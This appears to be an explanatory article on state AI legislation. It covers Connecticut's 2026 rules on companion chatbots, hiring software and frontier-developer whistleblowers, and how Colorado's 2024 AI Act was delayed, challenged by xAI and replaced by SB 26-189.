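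A company that offers a companion chatbot must use evidence-based methods to detect when a user clearly expresses a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. It must prevent the chatbot from encouraging such acts and refer the user to help, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If the user expresses the same risk again, the company must refer them to mental health services in line with good clinical practice. It must also publish this protocol on its website.

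The companion may not claim to be human. If a reasonable person could mistake it for one, the company must either keep a notice on the screen or repeat one during long conversations, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

The rules for minors go further. If a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must have measures to stop the companion from engaging in romantic or sexual conversation, encouraging disordered eating, or discouraging the user from seeking help from an adult. The measures must also stop the companion from manipulating the user to prolong a conversation, for instance by pretending to feel lonely when the user wants to leave. A company does not violate these rules if it reasonably believes the user is an adult, so the rules may not protect teenagers who convincingly lie about their age.

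The law's employment provisions cover software that processes personal data and is a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The term comes from the 2024 bills, but the threshold is now higher. Connecticut requires that a score "meaningfully" alter the outcome, whereas under Colorado's 2024 act the score only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. Employers must give notice before they make the decision, so they have to judge in advance whether the score will meet this threshold.

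Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. For violations up to the end of 2027, he may first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The notices become mandatory in October 2027, so this option applies only to violations in the first three months.

**Whistleblowers.** These rules apply to frontier developers, which the law defines as companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers may not punish employees for using the state's existing whistleblower law. They also may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing severe risks who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in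 damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let these employees report anonymously, keep them informed about the investigation and pass the reports to directors at least every three months. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which would hardly matter to a company that size. The attorney general can also seek a court order to stop the violation, which is likely the more serious threat.

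The law only tells the commissioner of economic and community development to plan a sandbox, although Lamont's office said it "establishes" one. The commissioner must also ask states that already have sandboxes whether they could recognize one another's programs. The legislature would probably have to pass another law before any company could join. The commissioner's department opposed Maroney's earlier bills.

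**Social media.** Platforms will need to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before showing minors feeds that an algorithm has personalized. By default, minors will have at most an hour a day of such feeds and no notifications between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. The rules start on January 1, 2028, according to Ungovr, a legal reference site.

### What a rejected job applicant gets

Suppose the Denver retailer from the earlier example also hires in Connecticut after October 1, 2027, and its software again scores an applicant below the recruiters' cutoff. The score meaningfully alters the outcome, so the law applies.

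Before deciding, the retailer must tell her in writing that it uses the software, what the software is for, and what kind of decision the retailer is making. The notice must also give the product's trade name, the categories of personal data it will analyze and how it will assess them, the sources of the data, and the retailer's contact details. If several employers reject her, she could use the trade names to find out whether they all used the same product, the kind of pattern Derek Mobley alleged in his lawsuit against Workday.

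After the rejection, the new rules do not require the retailer to tell her the reasons or how much the score counted, and they give her no right to correct an error or ask for a human review. Legal summaries by Holland & Knight and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) both describe a duty to explain a rejection, but the enacted text contains none. The firms probably relied at least partly on an earlier draft. Holland & Knight uses the term "automated employment-related decision process", which appears in the original statement of purpose on the Connecticut General Assembly's page for the bill but not in the law's employment rules. The Senate later replaced the bill's entire text.

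She can still file a discrimination complaint under Connecticut's existing employment law, and the 2026 act helps her a little. The retailer cannot defend itself by saying the software made the decision. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the retailer tested the software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, but the new rules do not require them to.

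The 2024 bill would have done more to prevent the problem. It would have required the retailer to have a policy for managing the risks of its high-risk systems and the software company to keep technical documentation. If the bill had matched Colorado's act on individual rights, as it did in most of its design, the rejected applicant would also have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct her data and an appeal. Colorado's 2026 replacement law keeps a right to correction and human review, so a rejected applicant there will have more recourse than one in Connecticut, even though both states gave up the broader model.

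### Maroney's plans for 2027

The 2026 law prepares for further legislation by creating a state panel to propose rules for general-purpose AI models and review other states' AI laws for ideas. As Senate chair of the General Law Committee, Maroney appoints one member. At least six voting seats go to industry representatives, so the panel may well be cautious.

Maroney has not waited for its advice. On July 8, 2026, the day after the governor of Illinois signed a law on the safety of advanced AI, Maroney issued a joint statement with Senate President Martin Looney and Majority Leader Bob Duff. They said the Illinois law requires developers to assess how likely their products are to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They called Connecticut's law "solid" but added that "we can do more", according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage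 of Tough A.I. Law* (2026). In September, Duff went further in *No new data centers in New England until we write the rules* (2026), calling for a halt to new data centers on the region's electricity grid until there were strict laws on AI.

The three senators want the 2027 legislature to follow New York, California and Illinois and adopt "stricter public safety requirements for AI developers". They did not publish a draft. Connecticut's current law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but its frontier rules do not require developers to look for them. A duty to look for them would move Maroney's work further from discrimination in everyday decisions and toward the dangers of the most powerful models. It could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which, as introduced, would block many new state requirements of this kind.

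## Why did Rodriguez replace his own law in Colorado?

Rodriguez passed the broad law that Maroney could not, but he never had a governor who fully supported it. When Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, he expressed "reservations" about its potential "to tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market", according to News From The States. Over the next two years, Rodriguez sponsored three bills to revise the law. He gave up on the first and turned the second into a bill to delay the law. The third became SB 26-189, which replaced it.

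In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised in a joint letter to address some concerns about the law and said they were willing to delay its enforcement, as Andrews (2025) reported in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. After that, opponents could point out that even the law's sponsor thought it needed changes. The privacy lawyer David Stauss told Andrews that before the bill passed, critics mainly said it was too friendly to business. Almost immediately after it passed, start-ups and venture capital investors began to argue that it would hurt innovation.

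### The bill he asked a committee to kill

Polis set up a task force of developers, deployers, business leaders, consumer groups and labor advocates, with Rodriguez as chair. Some of the complaints it faced were about drafting. For example, the lawyer Arsen Kourinian pointed out to Gross (2025, *California v Colorado*) that the law did not define the "narrow procedural tasks" it exempted.

On April 28, 2025, nine days before the legislative session ended, Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 318. It would have exempted small businesses from more of the rules, narrowed the right to appeal and removed the duty to report discrimination risks to the state, according to The Sum and Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes The Sum and Substance and took part in the talks, so its coverage is well informed but not neutral.

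Neither side liked the bill. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a technology trade group, said it was still unclear when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Her members wanted the law to cover fewer decisions, such as only those that no human reviewed. She also objected that companies would have only seven days to fix a violation. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO said that labor advocates had given business 90% of what it wanted and that this still had not been enough.

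At a committee hearing on May 5, Rodriguez first suggested cutting the bill down to a short delay of the law, from February to April 2026. After about a dozen groups and business owners had testified, he asked the committee to kill the bill instead. Democrats voted down a Republican amendment to delay the law until January 2027 and then killed the bill. Stauss thought it had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for how a model is used after its release, and the next attempt failed over the same disagreement.

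### The August 2025 special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, and also put the AI law on the agenda. He cited the 2024 letter and the cost of carrying out the law. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2025) that he thought a special session was the wrong place for the subject and that he had wanted to spend the summer preparing a bill for 2026.

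His new bill, Senate Bill 4, reduced the disclosures but still required companies to explain why an algorithm had counted against someone. A rival House bill with industry support would have postponed the rules until October 2026.

On Sunday, August 24, leading Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures further, let people correct information about themselves and changed the rules on liability, according to Wilson in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. Rodriguez said that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had all agreed to it. He probably overstated the support. The Colorado Chamber opposed the deal, and associations of school boards and school executives welcomed the delay that replaced it, saying they could not afford to comply with the 2024 law by February. But the Colorado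 Sun reported that some in the technology industry had been part of the tentative agreement.

The main dispute was over an amendment that Rodriguez introduced late that Sunday, which would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. A court could then order either company to pay for all of the harm, whatever its share of the blame, and leave it to recover the rest from the other. Suppose a court awards a job applicant $100,000 over a biased hiring tool, and the employer is three-quarters to blame because it used the tool for jobs the tool was not designed for. The software company might have to pay the full $100,000 and then pursue the employer for $75,000. This helps the applicant, who needs only one company that can pay, but it exposes the developer to liability for harm caused by customers it does not control.

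By Monday morning the deal was failing. Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". His House co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, said the large technology companies had refused to compromise and "did not want any liability".

Industry leaders described their objection more narrowly, saying that no other US jurisdiction had such a liability rule and that AI developers would leave Colorado, according to The Sum and Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. They also objected that the amendment removed safe-harbor language that would have shielded some companies from liability. Loren Furman, the Colorado Chamber's president, said the change would have meant "higher legal risks for all businesses". Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said some businesses were already pausing expansions or considering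 moves out of state.

In both accounts, liability ended the deal. Titone was probably wrong that the industry would accept no liability, because the Colorado Technology Association supported the 2026 bill, which divides liability according to fault. But that bill also required much less of companies, so the association might not have accepted the same division in August.

Senate Bill 4 was now likely to fail, and the special session could not end until legislators had settled the AI question. On Monday Rodriguez replaced the bill's contents with a provision delaying the 2024 law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone withdrew her name in protest. The bill passed the House 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. Rodriguez told senators he had now seen the Capitol "come apart at the seams" three times over AI.

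### A private working group and a federal lawsuit

On the Colorado Chamber's recommendation, Polis appointed a new working group after the special session, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The group negotiated largely in private. Furman was a member, as was Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a patient advocacy group. In March 2026 the working group published a draft bill that dropped most of the 2024 law's duties.

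On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 law. The company made six constitutional claims, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. One was that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. xAI also objected that the law banned discrimination but made an exception for efforts to increase diversity. Its complaint quoted Polis's signing statement and cited similar concerns from Weiser.

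The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It argued that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until different groups got similar results, so a law against discrimination would cause decisions based on race or sex. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the law advanced "a radical, far left worldview", according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The department's argument leaves out the law's standard of reasonable care, which did not require equal results. But the law did not specify how large a difference a careful company could leave in place, so some companies might well have made such adjustments to be safe.

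Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and on April 27 a magistrate judge made the agreement an order. The state may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has yet to file that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

This weakened Rodriguez's position because companies that rejected a compromise no longer risked facing the 2024 law on June 30. He introduced SB 26-189 four days after the order, although the working group had settled most of the bill's text in March.

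Nobody testified against the bill at its committee hearing on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported it. Consumer Reports, the Colorado Chamber and a communications workers' union asked for amendments. The committee approved it 5 to 0, and Polis signed it on May 14, nine days after the hearing and one day after the session ended. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, the bill's other Senate sponsor, said he heard nothing after applying for a job, then got it two weeks later when he applied "as James, not Rashad", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

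### How the two laws compare

The new law applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC* that the law covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The list of consequential decisions is nearly the same as in the old law, but Colorado Senate Democrats left legal services out of their summary of the list.

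The largest change removes the duties meant to prevent discrimination before it happened. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists those duties. EPIC also notes that many industries likely to use such technology are exempt from the new rules.

| Duty or right | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Care to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
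| Risk management program | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | Not required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of discrimination | Not required |
| Information from developer to deployer | Uses, training data, limitations and tests for discrimination | Uses, training data, limitations, risks and instructions for human review |
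| Notice before the decision | What the tool is and what it is for | That the deployer uses such a tool, and how to learn more |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons, the tool's contribution, and the type and source of data | The decision and the tool's role in it, within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction of errors | Yes | Yes, but only of factual personal data |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, in some cases |
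| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Suppose the Denver retailer from the earlier example rejects the same applicant in 2027. The new law applies because the software's score affected the outcome. The law required the retailer to tell her that it uses such a tool, but a prominent notice on its careers page can be enough.

Within 30 days of rejecting her, the retailer must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and tell her what rights she has. She can have a factual error corrected, such as the employment gap in the earlier example, but not the score, because the law excludes scores, predictions and opinions from correction. She can also ask for a meaningful human review, which could still get her an interview if the retailer has not filled the job.

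As before, she can sue only under existing discrimination law. A court would now divide the liability by fault. In the earlier example of a $100,000 award, the software company would owe $25,000 and the employer $75,000. Neither company can use a contract between them to shift liability for its own actions. In practice, she would have difficulty getting evidence, because the retailer no longer has to write an impact assessment that the attorney general could demand.

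### The limited right to cure

Rodriguez made one significant change to the working group's draft. The draft would have given companies up to 90 days to "cure" an alleged violation, meaning to fix it and avoid a penalty, and this right had no end date. Rodriguez cut the period to 60 days and had the right expire in 2030 unless the legislature renews it. He called the original version a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said that by 2030 companies should know whether they are giving a disclosure.

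The compromise is still generous to companies. It gives them 60 days to fix a violation, while Rodriguez's own bill a year earlier would have given them seven. A company that posts no notice can wait until the attorney general complains, post one within the 60 days and usually pay no penalty. That does little for an applicant who lost out on a job in the meantime. But in the first years, many violations will probably be honest mistakes about an unfamiliar law, and a limited grace period is a reasonable response to those.

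### Rodriguez's verdict

Rodriguez blamed lobbying for the end of the 2024 law. He told the committee on May 5 that technology companies had spent "massive amounts of money", enough to build a new wing or a ballroom at the Capitol, but he gave no figure. Lobbying was clearly intense, and Senator Julie Gonzales had complained about it on the Senate floor during the special session. But it doesn't fully explain why the law was replaced. School officials worried about the cost of complying, and Polis and Weiser, both Democrats, had wanted changes since 2024. Lobbying may have influenced them too, but Rodriguez had agreed with them in writing that the law needed work.

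Rodriguez said of the new bill, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that," and described it as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". The Sum and Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026) reported that on the Colorado Chamber's podcast a few days earlier, he had called it "just like a notice bill" that still achieved some of the basic goals. At the signing he said of the 2024 law, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." He had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination, and he hoped the threat of liability under the new bill would lead them to do so anyway. That hope is reasonable for large developers with a reputation to protect, but applicants who never learn that a tool is biased will not sue.

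He also made two statements about the federal government that are hard to reconcile. He told the committee that the bill responded to the Trump administration's decision to "go a different direction on regulating AI". In the podcast interview, however, he said that he had not structured the bill to meet federal concerns and that the xAI lawsuit had no merit.

Both can be true if he meant that federal hostility limited what he could pass, but that he had not drafted the text to survive in court. The timing partly supports this reading, since the working group published its draft before xAI sued. But Trump's executive order had named Colorado's law three months before the draft came out, so the group's members knew what the administration objected to. The new law removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, and EPIC thought this might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. *Trump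 administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the repealed law for criticism.

### Rodriguez's departure and the unfinished rules

Rodriguez cannot continue the work in the Senate after his second term ends in January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Term Limit Information for Members of the Colorado State Senate* (2026) confirms that he could not run again. He does not appear to have announced what he will do next.

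On November 5, Senate Democrats chose Dylan Roberts, a centrist from Frisco, to succeed Rodriguez as majority leader. The next day, House Democrats chose Jennifer Bacon, a progressive who had co-sponsored SB 26-189, as speaker (Sealover, 2026, *House Democrats swing to the left in choosing new speaker, majority leader*). An attempt to restore some of the 2024 duties would therefore probably do better in the House than in the Senate. It would also need the signature of Weiser, now the governor-elect (Pagosa Daily Post, 2026, *Colorado Senate Republicans Elect Senator Lisa Frizell Minority Leader*).

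Attorney General Weiser has until December 31 to adopt final rules on what companies must tell people after a rejection. His department published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

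Weiser's department had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The objection has some force because Weiser is about to leave office.

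The April court order already gives companies stronger protection, at least for a while. SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts the final rules to ask for an injunction, and that deadline could fall as late as January 28. The state can never penalize violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. If xAI drops the case instead, the order will presumably end with it. Until those 14 days pass or xAI drops the case, a retailer that ignores a rejected applicant's request for human review risks no penalty from the state.
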